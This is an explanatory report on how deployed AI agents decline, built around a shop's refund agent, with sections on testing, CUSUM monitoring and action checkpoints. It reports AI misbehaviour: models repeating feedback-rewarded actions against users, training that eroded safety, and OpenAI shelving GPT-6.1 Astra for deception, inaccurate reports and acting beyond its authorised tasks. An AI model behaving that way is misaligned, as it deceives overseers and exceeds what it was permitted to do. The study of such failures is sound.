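Their networks were small by current standards. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same problem in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle. After every cycle, the researchers trained a temporary copy on Vietnamese to see how quickly it learned. All the models eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly, but the slowdown began later in the larger ones. It began after the first cycle in the smallest model and after the seventh in one with 83 million parameters. Plasticity also declined when the mix of languages stayed constant.

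Seven cycles come to 280 billion tokens. At 7,000 claims a week and 500 tokens per claim, the shop would need more than 1,500 years to reach that total. The comparison is rough because the shop's model had already been trained at length before the shop got it, but forgetting is still the more likely problem. Frequent updates can also help a model. Madaan and colleagues found that models that continued from the previous month's weights predicted later months better than models restarted each time from the original.

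### Feedback loops and training on a system's own outputs

A system that acts also shapes the data it will receive later. Dohare and colleagues point out that a reinforcement learner's data can change even in a constant environment, because its own behaviour changes. The shop's agent can attract the claims that it handles badly. Suppose it pays a fraction p of false claims, and each one it pays brings in k more the following week as the news spreads. Then

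false claims next week = p × k × false claims this week

With p at 0.3 and k at 4, false claims grow by 20% a week, so 10 a week become about 89 after 12 weeks. To the auditors, this would look like an ordinary label shift, with a falling share of valid claims. But customers in general haven't become less honest. The growth would stop if the agent paid fewer than one in four false claims.

A system can also learn from its own output. If the shop used the agent's unaudited decisions as training examples, about 2% of the answers in those examples would be wrong, and the agent would learn to repeat those mistakes with nothing to correct them. Shao and colleagues studied Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model invents programming tasks and then learns by solving them. They checked two models every 10 steps over 200 steps of this training and found that the models' responses to harmful requests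 became steadily less safe, though nobody had trained them to be. The checks measured safety, not programming skill, so a system can improve at the work it is practising while getting worse at something nobody is checking.

### Memory that ages between sessions

An agent with frozen weights can still decline if it keeps notes. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes one way this can happen, in which the agent saves interactions that earned good feedback and looks up similar ones to guide later decisions. Shao and colleagues gave leading models records of past successes in sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated whatever had earned good feedback, against the interests of the user or the business. In one medical case, the agent reassured a patient with a gunshot wound and recommended deep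 breathing. The researchers wrote these records by hand, so the figure doesn't measure how often memories from real use cause this behavior.

Memory can also fail without teaching the agent any bad habits. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, built a test called AgingBench that follows an agent over many sessions. It separates four mechanisms, which the refund agent might show as follows:

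- **Compression:** the agent shortens its notes to save space and drops the fact that one kettle has a two-year guarantee.
- **Interference:** notes on similar kettles pile up, and the agent finds the guarantee for the wrong one.
- **Revision:** the deadline changes from 30 days to 14, but the agent still uses the old note.
- **Maintenance:** the engineers replace the model that writes the notes, and the new one deletes facts the old one had kept.

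Zhu and colleagues planted facts in simulated conversations, and later asked the agents questions that a program could mark. The main tests ran for 50 sessions, with ten rounds of questions from session 8 onwards. They compared ten memory systems. These are results for three of them with the model Claude Haiku 5.5:

| Memory system | Facts missing from memory | Loss of accuracy on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with an old value |
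|---|---|---|---|
| Stores everything and searches it | 0% | 29% | 56% |
| Keeps a running summary | 60% | 24% | 35% |
| Lets the model manage its own notes | 1% | 3% | 4% |

The self-managed notes hardly deteriorated over time, but the same memory system lost 76% of its facts when it used the older GPT-4o mini. A better model helped much less when the system stored everything, because a model can't use a note that the search doesn't find. Replacing the model partway through did little harm to most systems, but one system that continually rewrote its notes lost a further 64% of its stored facts when one particular model replaced another.

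The agents rarely reported that they had lost a fact. When the search returned the wrong note, they usually gave a wrong answer in a normal-looking reply. The instructions asked for a bare value, which may have made them less likely to say they didn't know. Agents did even worse when a task depended on a fact but didn't ask for it directly, as when a user asked for an email to "my gym" without naming it. An agent may therefore apply the refund policy less well than its scores on a quiz about the policy suggest.

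To find out where a memory fails, Zhu and colleagues ask the same questions under three conditions. The agent first uses its memory as usual. Next, the tester finds the relevant notes for it. Finally, the tester gives it the original passages from the conversations. If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the accuracies in these conditions, then

search error = A₂ − A₁

writing error = A₃ − A₂

reasoning error = 1 − A₃

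Suppose the refund agent scores 60%, 70% and 95%. Ten points of its error come from searching, 25 from notes it wrote badly or deleted, and 5 from misusing the information in front of it. The shop should change how the agent writes its notes before paying for a better search or a better model. The researchers treat such results as approximate pointers to the cause. Their test used invented histories and did not run over real time, so it can't show how many months a memory will last.

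### Changed tools and suppliers

A system that relies on a hosted language model can change even when its operator changes nothing. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that hosting companies update the weights, safety rules and servers without changing the address that customers' software calls. By contrast, ordinary software suppliers usually give each update a version number and let the customer choose when to adopt it.

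Such changes happen, but most services seem stable for months. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months, comparing the probabilities each gave for a single token. It found no changes on 160 of the models and 37 suspected changes on the other 29. Two suppliers, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they couldn't share details. The method costs about 14 cents a year per model, but only some suppliers reveal the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents one that needs only the model's answers. Both methods can detect that a model has changed, but not whether it has become worse at deciding refunds.

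A change in a tool can also cause a decline, even when the agent and the customers stay the same. For example, if a courier's tracking service starts to write "handed over" instead of "delivered", the agent may conclude that parcels are missing.

### Errors within one run

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measured decline over minutes instead of months. Nine models did tasks with 2 to 32 dependent steps, such as keeping track of account balances or following a hidden chain of links. Errors compounded as in the earlier 50-step example, so the chance of completing H steps was roughly r^H, where r is the chance of getting one step right. This curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. On the chain of links, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in every attempt with 2 or 4 steps, 67% of attempts with 8, and 27% with 16.

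Mittal also tested whether the number of steps or the length of the text caused the decline. When the models saw only a shortened history, performance fell faster as steps increased, so an operator who trims an agent's history to save money may make it less reliable. Giving all the instructions at once lowered performance but didn't change the rate of decline. These results suggest that the number of steps matters more than the length of the text.

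Mittal reports an average r of 0.61 and projects a 42% success rate over 8 steps, but 0.61 to the power of 8 is about 2%. The projection may average separate curves for different models and tasks, although Mittal doesn't describe it that way. Accuracy per step also fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, so r isn't constant. The tasks were artificial, and the models were mostly small or old. METR's standard estimate of the time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, was about 11 hours, so sixteen steps is not a general limit.

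A decline within runs can't explain a rise in errors over a year unless the runs get longer. Suppose the shop adds checks during the year, so a typical claim takes 12 steps instead of 6. If the agent stays 99.7% reliable at each step, the error rate rises from 1.8% to 3.5%.

### Finding the cause

The engineers start with the easiest test. The 200 claims from the consistency tests can serve as sentinel cases, a fixed set with known answers that they rerun regularly and never use for training. They run the saved January version on these cases, using the tool responses recorded at the time. It makes about as many mistakes as it always has, so the supplier probably hasn't changed the underlying model. The current version makes more mistakes than it did in the spring, so the agent itself has changed. They run each case several times because answers vary even when nothing has changed. *Behavioral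 Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) likewise reruns a fixed set of prompts and looks for changes in the distribution of answers.

Sentinel cases can't reveal problems with new products, so the engineers next compare both versions on old and new claims. This is a small version of Luu and colleagues' design. They use the 3,000 audited claims from each month and count the wrong decisions:

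| | January claims | December claims |
|---|---|---|
| January version | 60 | 150 |
| December version | 93 | 120 |

January's version makes 90 more mistakes on December's claims than on January's, so the claims, or the information that comes with them, have changed. December's version makes 33 more mistakes on January's claims than January's version does, so it has lost some ability that the earlier version had. But it does better on December's claims, so going back to January's version would add 30 mistakes a month.

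Most of the 33 extra mistakes come from the notes in the agent's memory and not from its weights, though they look like forgetting. When the engineers clear the memory in a copy of December's agent and rerun the January claims, the count falls from 93 to 66. They shouldn't delete all the notes, however, because some describe new products, and clearing the memory raises the count on December's claims from 120 to 131.

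Then the engineers check what the agent depends on. The courier changed the wording of its tracking records in October. When the engineers put the old wording back into December's records, the current version makes 85 mistakes instead of 120. The new wording therefore accounts for 35 of the 60 extra mistakes a month.

Last, they check the labels, which here are the auditors' verdicts. Auditors reassess a mixture of January and December decisions without seeing the dates, using the policy in force when each customer claimed. If they now mark more of the January decisions wrong than they did at the time, stricter auditing explains part of the apparent decline. This check comes last because it takes the most staff time, but a shop that has just hired new auditors should do it first.

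| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The old version does worse on sentinel cases than it used to, with the same recorded tool responses | The supplier changed the model |
| The old version does well on old claims and badly on new ones | The world or a tool changed |
| Restoring a tool's old responses removes the errors | The tool changed |
| Identical claims now have different right answers | Concept shift |
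| Errors within each type of claim are steady, but the mix has changed | Covariate or label shift |
| False claims come mainly from people the agent has paid before, or their friends | Feedback loop |
| The new version does worse on old claims until its memory is cleared | Memory ageing |
| The new version does worse on old claims even with its memory cleared | Forgetting |
| A fresh copy learns new claims from the same data better than the updated agent does | Loss of plasticity |
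| Errors are steady among claims with the same number of steps, but claims now take more steps | Longer runs |
| Auditors now judge old decisions more strictly | Changed labels |

Several rows can apply at once, as they do in the shop. To make the comparison, an operator also needs a saved copy of the old version, including its memory and the tool responses it received. An operator who kept only the weights can't use the comparison to tell forgetting from memory ageing, and one whose supplier has withdrawn the old model can't run the old version.

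## Testing for rare sudden failures and for slow ones

The engineers could trace the agent's decline because they had kept January's version and could compare it with the one running a year later. Before a release, they have no later version to compare, and they can't wait a year for one. The fault that refunds every open order is hard to test for because it is rare. It happens about once in 100,000 runs, which at 1,000 claims a day is about once every 100 days, so a trial of ordinary length will probably miss it.

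Rare sudden failures and slow ones need separate test programmes. To find a rare and expensive failure, the engineers need to run the agent on as many unusual and hostile cases as they can, in any order. To measure a slow decline, they need ordinary claims in their usual proportions and in the order they arrived, without hostile cases mixed in, because those would spoil the measurement.

A short trial also can't reveal a slow decline. If the error rate climbs steadily from 2% to 4% over a year, it reaches about 2.08% after two weeks. The auditors would have to check about 400,000 decisions at each rate to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, but the shop receives only 14,000 claims in two weeks.

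### How much a clean trial proves

Suppose the engineers run the agent on 3,000 trial claims and it never refunds an order other than the one in the claim. If the true chance of this error is p per claim, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean trial 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

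p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three in statistics says that if n trials produce no failures, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 3,000 trial claims without a failure, the bound is one in 1,000, so an agent that handles 1,000 claims a day could still average one failure a day.

The true rate may be far lower, but the trial can't show that. To bring the bound down to one in 100,000, the shop would need 300,000 clean trials, or 300 days' worth of claims. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a car maker that considers one accident bad enough to outweigh 100 million miles of faultless driving. It would need to test for at least 100 million miles, or 300 million for 95% confidence under the rule of three. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. If the engineers then repair the agent, they must restart the count because they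 are testing a new version.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same mix of claims as live use. Running 300 claims ten times each doesn't count as 3,000 independent trials, because the fault may depend on something that none of the 300 claims contains. The check on the results must also be able to detect the failure. A script that checks only whether the right order got its refund would pass an agent that also refunded four other orders.

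### Searching for failures

Engineers can learn more from each trial by choosing trials instead of running them at random. Uesato and colleagues tested agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated human figure standing. In the median case, the human figure fell once in 110,000 attempts. Random testing would have needed more attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a fall than training had taken, which was fewer than 300,000.

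An agent fails often while it is learning, so the researchers trained a second network on those failures to predict which starting conditions were dangerous. To test the finished agent, they drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed. The search took a median of 33 attempts for the human figure and 5 for the car, compared with about 1,000 for random testing. For the human figure, it took six minutes instead of 77 hours, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

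The search depends on the finished agent failing in ways related to its earlier failures. The researchers also tried the simpler method of rerunning the starting positions that had caused falls during training. This was usually much faster than random testing. However, it found no failures in one agent, because that agent had learned to handle those positions, but the agent could still fall from others.

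Testing that searches for failures will exaggerate the failure rate, so the results need a correction. If the test includes a kind of case ten times as often as live use does, each failure on it should count as a tenth of a failure. With this correction, known as importance sampling, Uesato and colleagues could reliably estimate the human figure's failure rate to within a factor of three from 15,000 attempts, whereas random testing needed 510,000.

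The shop could do something similar by hand. Suppose customers with three or more open orders send 1% of claims, and the agent wrongly refunds all their orders in one of every 1,000 such claims, but never for anyone else. Testing 3,000 random claims has a 3% chance of revealing the fault, while testing 3,000 from this group has a 95% chance. If the agent fails on three of the group's claims, the estimated overall rate is 1% × 3/3,000, or one in 100,000. That estimate assumes the agent handles the other 99% of claims safely, which this test hasn't examined, so a search is better at finding failures than at showing there are none.

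### Fault injection and accelerated tests

Fault injection, which the engineers used when they made the agent's tools fail, can also help estimate how often a rare failure will happen. Pan and colleagues suggest injecting crashes, missing responses and wrong values, and corrupting the agent's memory. Suppose the confirmation of a refund gets lost on one claim in 10,000, and the agent then pays again in 20% of those cases. The shop would wait about 1,000 days for 100 lost confirmations, but the engineers can cause 100 in an afternoon. The expected rate of double payment is one in 50,000 claims, or one every 50 days. The 20% comes from the test and the one in 10,000 from the payment logs. Without those logs, the shop would know that the agent could pay twice but not how often to expect it.

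Fault injection can also test the safeguards. The engineers could change a $20 price to $2,000 in a copy of the order database and check that the $200 limit blocks the refund. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which Tan and colleagues disrupted agents' web traffic and found that reliability depended on both the model and the software around it.

Manufacturers have a related method for products that last for years. They run them harder or hotter than usual, then use a statistical model to predict how long they would last in ordinary use. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) adapts these accelerated tests to AI:

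| Kind of acceleration | Example from the paper | Refund agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Use rate | Driving a test car 200 miles a day instead of 20 | Running 10,000 claims overnight |
| Input data | Testing face recognition on identical twins | Claims from one household with nearly identical orders |
| Operating environment | Testing in situations outside the training data | A recall that brings 3,000 claims in a weekend |

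The engineers need the acceleration factor to predict the ordinary failure rate from the test results. This factor is the failure rate under stress divided by the rate in ordinary use. If the agent gets 40 in 100 difficult claims wrong and 2 in 100 ordinary ones, the factor is 20. If a new version gets only 20 in 100 difficult claims wrong, dividing by 20 predicts an ordinary error rate of 1%. That prediction holds only if the update left the factor unchanged, and the update may have taught the agent to handle the test's particular difficulties and little else. For hardware, engineers can often calculate the factor from the known effects of heat on materials. Nobody has a similar way to calculate it for refund claims, so the shop has to measure it, which it can't do for a failure too rare to observe in ordinary use.

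Stresses can also combine. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as a missing photograph or a slow database, make 1,024 combinations. Pan and colleagues recommend experimental designs that vary several conditions together. Six well-chosen combinations include every pair of settings, but they may still miss a fault that needs three conditions at once.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from ordinary trials

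A trial can reveal a risk even if nothing goes wrong. For example, an agent that handled a claim correctly may have had a 1% chance of falsifying the order date. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to predict behaviour that a small test hasn't produced.

They estimate the chance of the unwanted behaviour for each trial query. They can do this by running the query many times or, more cheaply, by adding up the evidence in the probabilities that the model gives to the words of one particular bad answer. Let p(n) be the chance that only one query in n exceeds, so p(100) marks off the worst 1% of queries. For the worst queries, a straight line fits well:

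log n = c + k × s(n), where s(n) = −log(−log p(n))

The researchers fit the constants c and k to the ten highest scores, then extend the line to values of n larger than their test. On this line, −log p(n) shrinks by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. For the refund agent, the results might be:

| Number of claims | Chance of a falsified date on the worst claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻³, or 1 in 1,000 | Test |
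| 1,000 | 10⁻², or 1 in 100 | Test |
| 10,000 | 10^−1.33, or about 1 in 22 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−0.89, or about 1 in 8 | Forecast |

The exponent shrinks by a third at each step. In 100 days, the shop should therefore expect at least one claim that has about a one-in-eight chance of making the agent falsify a date each time it is submitted. A customer who kept resubmitting that claim would soon succeed.

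A behaviour that is rare on any single claim can also be likely to appear at least once over many claims. If it has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing on each claim, it has a 63% chance of appearing within ten days.

Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For requests about making dangerous substances, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make a system look safer than it is. Jones and colleagues' method also worked on multiple-choice questions that offered a model the chance to gain power or avoid being shut down, though these answers may not match what a model does in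 practice.

The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Fraudsters would break this assumption as soon as they shared a message that worked. The line is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual query can shift it. Jones and colleagues checked it only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Each weekly update also changes the shop's agent, so a forecast for 100,000 claims would be useful only if the shop kept one version for 100 days.

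### Training on the past and testing on later data

The shop can test for slow failures without waiting by using claims from a past year. The engineers train a version of the agent on claims up to the end of June, freeze it, and test it on July's claims, then August's, and so on. If it gets 2% wrong in July and 3% in December, they have a rough idea of how long a frozen version would last. Madaan and colleagues did this with a model that summarised news. On later months, a version trained once, in January 2012, had a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) about 30% higher than one updated every month.

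The engineers have to keep later information out of the training. If they shuffled the whole year's claims and set aside a random tenth for testing, the agent would be tested on December's claims after learning from other December claims, and the results would not show the decline. Madaan and colleagues criticise earlier studies that used future data to choose a method's settings. A language model may also have been trained on text about the test period before the shop acquired it. For example, the training data for a model trained this year may include last year's change to the kettle.

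One half-year may be unusually calm, so it helps to repeat the test from several starting dates, as Vela and colleagues did. The result still holds only if future changes resemble past ones. If the courier never changed the wording of its records during the test period, the test can't show what would happen if it did.

### Simulating a long deployment

Testing a frozen agent on old claims leaves out its growing memory and its effect on customers. The engineers can include both by creating artificial customers and running the agent through a simulated year of 365,000 claims, with its notes and weekly updates switched on. AgingBench tests memory in a similar way over 50 sessions. Such tests have to run long enough to catch slow failures. Dohare and colleagues' walking robot improved for about 3 million steps before it collapsed, so a test that stopped at that point would have missed the failure.

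The engineers also have to decide how the artificial customers behave. In the earlier example of a feedback loop, the agent paid 30% of false claims, and each payment attracted k more false claims. These die out if k is 3 and grow if k is 4. The engineers can try a range of values, but they can't learn from the simulation which is right.

Some failures appear only in the real environment. Williams and Yampolskiy report that bursting appeared only when an adaptive controller was running a real machine, so its designers could not predict it. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* cites Fremont and colleagues' comparison of simulated and track tests for self-driving cars. Of the tests that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. The remaining 6.7% is a very large share for an operator trying to rule out a failure that happens once in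 100,000 runs.

Recorded traffic can make a simulation more realistic. The system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour that OpenAI made by simulating a deployment on internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. However, recorded requests can't include questions about a product that didn't exist at the time.

### Replaying a sequence of updates

The refund agent began approving late claims after a series of weekly updates, each of which may have looked harmless on its own. To see how the behavior developed, the engineers can restore January's version and reapply the updates in order, testing the agent after each one. It might approve 5% of late test claims at the start, 12% after three weeks, 40% after six and 95% after ten. The engineers can then repeat the updates without the ratings. If approvals stay near 5%, the ratings caused the behavior.

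The shop can test a new update procedure in the same way before adopting it. Running it on last year's data might take a few days, and repeating the run with different random seeds would show how much the results depend on luck.

The records contain customers' ratings only for decisions the original agent made. If the replayed agent refuses a claim that the original agent paid, nobody knows how the customer would have rated the refusal. The engineers must guess the rating or leave the claim out, so a replay becomes less reliable as its decisions diverge from the original ones. The replay also includes only the changes that happened last year. An update procedure that handled those well could still teach the agent a bad habit when customers find a new way to win refunds.

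### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of the model's test results. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it used external tools when doing so was unsafe.

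The model had improved in another respect, as it was less likely to ease off when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its work. A test that measured only completed tasks might have favoured the new model, because a persistent agent finishes more tasks. The shop could face the same choice if a new version passed fewer claims to staff but issued more unauthorised refunds.

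These reports don't give the failure rates or OpenAI's threshold, so outsiders can't judge how far short the model fell. If ordinary tests show a difference between two models, the behaviour behind it is probably fairly common. The decision therefore shows that test results can stop a release, but it is little evidence that tests would catch a failure that happens once in 100,000 runs.

OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model for further reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes improvements in professional work but gives no results for honesty or staying within scope. A buyer should ask for those results and for results on new tests, because training against a known test can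 remove the failures it detects and leave others.

The shop should set its own threshold before it sees any results. It might require an error rate of at most 2.5% on ordinary claims and no unauthorised refunds in 3,000 trial claims. A staged release, which starts with a small share of customers, could then provide further evidence.

### Choosing tests for each kind of failure

The engineers would have needed both kinds of test to find the kettle failure. Stress tests on a new agent would have found nothing wrong, because it still handled kettle claims well. An ordinary test on later claims would have included too few kettle claims to reveal the problem. The engineers would have had to take an agent that had been running for several months and give it a few hundred recent claims for each rarely returned product. They could then have simulated a recall of the product it handled worst.

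| Kind of failure | Most useful tests | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective, acute | A search among claims that reward wrong payments; forecasts from the worst trial claims | A trick that customers haven't yet invented; an agent that recognises tests |
| Wrong objective, chronic | Replayed updates, with a check of proxy against goal after each | Customers' reactions to decisions the original agent never made |
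| Erratic behaviour, acute | Fault injection; large numbers of runs concentrated on risky claims | A combination of faults that nobody tried |
| Erratic behaviour, chronic | Repeated runs on ordinary and reworded claims | Wording that doesn't appear in the sample |
| Gradual decline, acute | Stress tests on an older version, using recent claims for each product | A product with no past claims |
| Gradual decline, chronic | Training on the past and testing on later data; long simulated deployments; replayed updates | A change unlike any in the records or the simulation |

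## Setting monitors and alarm thresholds

Every test before release can miss something, so the shop also has to monitor the agent in live use. It needs limits on single actions for events that must not happen even once, and statistics collected over many decisions for slow changes that no single decision would reveal.

The auditors would probably miss the fault that refunds every open order, because they check only one claim in ten. If they did see it, they would record one wrong decision among the hundred they checked that day. A rule that compares the order number on each refund with the one in the claim would block the first improper payment. But the rule can't detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7%, because the extra wrong refunds would each be for the right order and under $200.

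### Limits on every action

Pan and colleagues recommend that an agent's tool calls, requests for credentials, changes to stored data and outgoing messages all pass through a checkpoint that the agent cannot disable or alter. The shop could put one between the agent and the payment system, with these rules:

- a refund is at most $200
- the order number matches the one in the claim
- no order gets a second refund
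- the agent pays at most 150 refunds an hour and $100,000 a day

The last rule uses a running total, but the software checks it before each payment, so it can stop any payment that would break the rule. The owner also knows that the agent can't pay out more than $30,000 in an hour, whatever goes wrong with it.

Fixed rules can't catch a failure in which every step is permitted. An agent that changes a customer's delivery address, resends an order and then refunds it may be handling three ordinary requests or helping a thief. Pan and colleagues suggest adding a monitor that compares the whole sequence of actions with the task the agent was given. Such a monitor relies on judgement, so it will sometimes be wrong. They cite studies in which combining the rules with such a monitor supported rapid rollback, although it was still hard to work out from the records what had gone wrong and where.

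### The cumulative-sum chart

Suppose the shop has extended the agent to damaged goods, which are harder to judge, and accepts an overall error rate of 5%. It wants to know if the rate rises to 7%. That increase would add 20 wrong decisions and $800 in costs a day.

The auditors can't see a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7% in one day's results. They would expect to find five wrong decisions in 100 before the rise and seven after it. But even at 5% they would find seven or more on nearly one day in four, so an alarm set to go off at seven would give too many false alarms to stay useful for long.

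A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, solves this by carrying evidence over from one case to the next. It keeps a score that starts at zero. After each audited case, the software adds

ln(0.07 / 0.05) = +0.336 if the decision was wrong

ln(0.93 / 0.95) = −0.021 if it was right

If the result is below zero, the software sets the score back to zero. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 4.

The steps come from comparing the two error rates. A wrong decision is 1.4 times as likely at 7% as at 5%, so it adds the natural logarithm of 1.4, or 0.336, to the score. A right decision is slightly less likely at 7%, so it lowers the score a little. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, so when the score has climbed from zero to 4, the results since it left zero are e⁴, or about 55, times as likely at 7% as at 5%. Resetting negative scores to zero keeps months of good results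 from hiding a new problem.

Here are eight days after a rise, with the score updated once a day for simplicity:

| Day | Wrong out of 100 | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | +0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 8 | +0.73 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 5 | −0.34 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 9 | +1.09 | 1.51 |
| 5 | 7 | +0.38 | 1.88 |
| 6 | 10 | +1.45 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 7 | +0.38 | 3.71 |
| 8 | 8 | +0.73 | 4.44 |

Day 3 was ordinary, but it removed only part of the evidence from day 2. The alarm went off on day 8, although that day's count was unremarkable.

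Hospitals have used this chart for years. According to *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026), the chart's first major use in the field was to track whether the death rate among a surgeon's patients had risen above an acceptable level.

### Choosing the threshold

A monitor with a lower threshold detects a real rise sooner but raises more false alarms. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) describes the usual measure of both effects, the average run length, which is the average number of samples before an alarm. Engineers calculate it once for a process that has changed and once for one that hasn't.

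To calculate it for the shop, we need the average change in the score per case. At a 7% error rate this is

0.07 × 0.3365 − 0.93 × 0.0213 = +0.00377

and at 5% it is

0.05 × 0.3365 − 0.95 × 0.0213 = −0.00339

With h as the threshold, the standard approximations are

cases to detection ≈ (h − 1 + e⁻ʰ) / 0.00377

cases between false alarms ≈ (eʰ − h − 1) / 0.00339

For h = 4, these give 3.018 / 0.00377, or about 800 cases, and 49.6 / 0.00339, or about 14,600. Other thresholds give:

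| Threshold | Cases to detect 7% | Cases between false alarms | Days, at 100 audits a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 540 | 4,700 | 5 and 47 |
| 4 | 800 | 14,600 | 8 and 146 |
| 5 | 1,060 | 42,000 | 11 and 420 |

Raising the threshold by one adds less than three days to the average detection time but roughly triples the average time between false alarms. The formulas ignore that the score usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it, so the true averages are somewhat longer. Engineers can check the calculated averages by simulation. A false alarm can also come sooner than the average. With a threshold of 4, the shop still has about a one in five chance of a false alarm in any 30 days.

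The right threshold depends on the cost of delays and false alarms. Suppose each false alarm costs $1,000 in engineers' time. A threshold of 3 would cause about five more false alarms a year than a threshold of 4, costing about $5,000, but would save about $2,000 each time the error rate really rose to 7%. The lower threshold would be worth choosing only if such rises happened about three times a year or more.

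The same chart responds much faster to a large change. If half the agent's decisions were wrong, the score would rise by an average of 0.158 a case and reach 4 after about 25 cases. By then the agent would have settled about 250 claims and got 125 of them wrong, at a cost of $5,000. This assumes the auditors check cases throughout the day. If they check everything in the evening, a fault that starts in the morning will have cost nearly $20,000 by then.

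Small changes may go unnoticed for a long time. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) writes the chart in an equivalent form that adds 1 − k to the score for each wrong case and subtracts k for each right one. For the shop, k is 0.0595. The score tends to fall when the error rate is below 5.95%, so a rise from 5% to 5.5% might not cause an alarm for months. A shop that cares about a rise of that size needs a chart designed for it and many more audits.

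The shop also has to know its normal error rate. If it estimated 5% from 1,000 audits, the true rate could easily be 6%, and the chart would then give a false alarm about every three weeks. An estimate from 5,000 audits would be accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points. The engineers also shouldn't reset the score after each weekly update. The auditors check only 700 decisions a week and detection takes 800 audits on average, so a chart that restarted each week would miss most rises to 7%.

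### Counts, mileage and clustered errors

CUSUM works with cases, so it doesn't matter if claims triple during a sale. Simple counts of failures don't have this protection, which is why Pan and colleagues divided the self-driving cars' exits from autonomous mode, or disengagements, by the miles driven. They also used the 479 disengagements to test whether each manufacturer's rate was changing from month to month:

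| Manufacturer | Disengagements | Change per mile, each month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | −2.1% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | −7.0% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | +0.8% | −4% to +5% |

Cruise and Pony AI were improving. Waymo's rate may have been falling, but the data are also consistent with a flat rate, so Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest course is to keep monitoring rather than report progress.

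The width of these intervals depends on how clustered the failures are. The Poisson model, the simplest model of counts, assumes that failures occur independently, so the variance of a count equals its mean. The variance of Waymo's monthly counts was about twice their mean. Pan and colleagues therefore multiplied the standard error of Waymo's trend by the square root of 2.03, which raised it from 0.011 to 0.016. With the smaller standard error, Waymo's improvement would have looked close to statistically significant.

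These trends apply only to four companies' test cars, and the correction for clustering doesn't explain why the failures cluster. But any operator who counts failures has to adjust for the amount of work done and for clustering, and can do so in the same way.

Clustering also affects the CUSUM chart, because its false-alarm rate was calculated for independent errors. Suppose fraudsters send nearly identical claims in large batches, so the number of wrong decisions in the audit varies twice as much as it would if errors were independent. A similar approximation then gives one false alarm every 26 days instead of every 146. Raising the threshold to 6.75 would restore the original interval, but detection would take about 13 days instead of 8.

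### Late and missing verdicts

A decision can go on the chart only after someone has judged it. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a hospital chart that records whether each patient had a bad outcome within a fixed number of days. If that period is 30 days, today's operations won't appear on the chart for 30 days.

The shop has the same problem with damaged goods if its auditors can't judge a claim until the parcel comes back two weeks later. If errors on those claims rise, the alarm comes after about 22 days instead of 8, and the cost of waiting grows from $6,400 to $17,600. Judging earlier would save time, but some decisions that looked right would later turn out wrong. The engineers could keep an early chart based on photographs and a later one based on the returned goods, and learn from past cases how often the early judgment changes.

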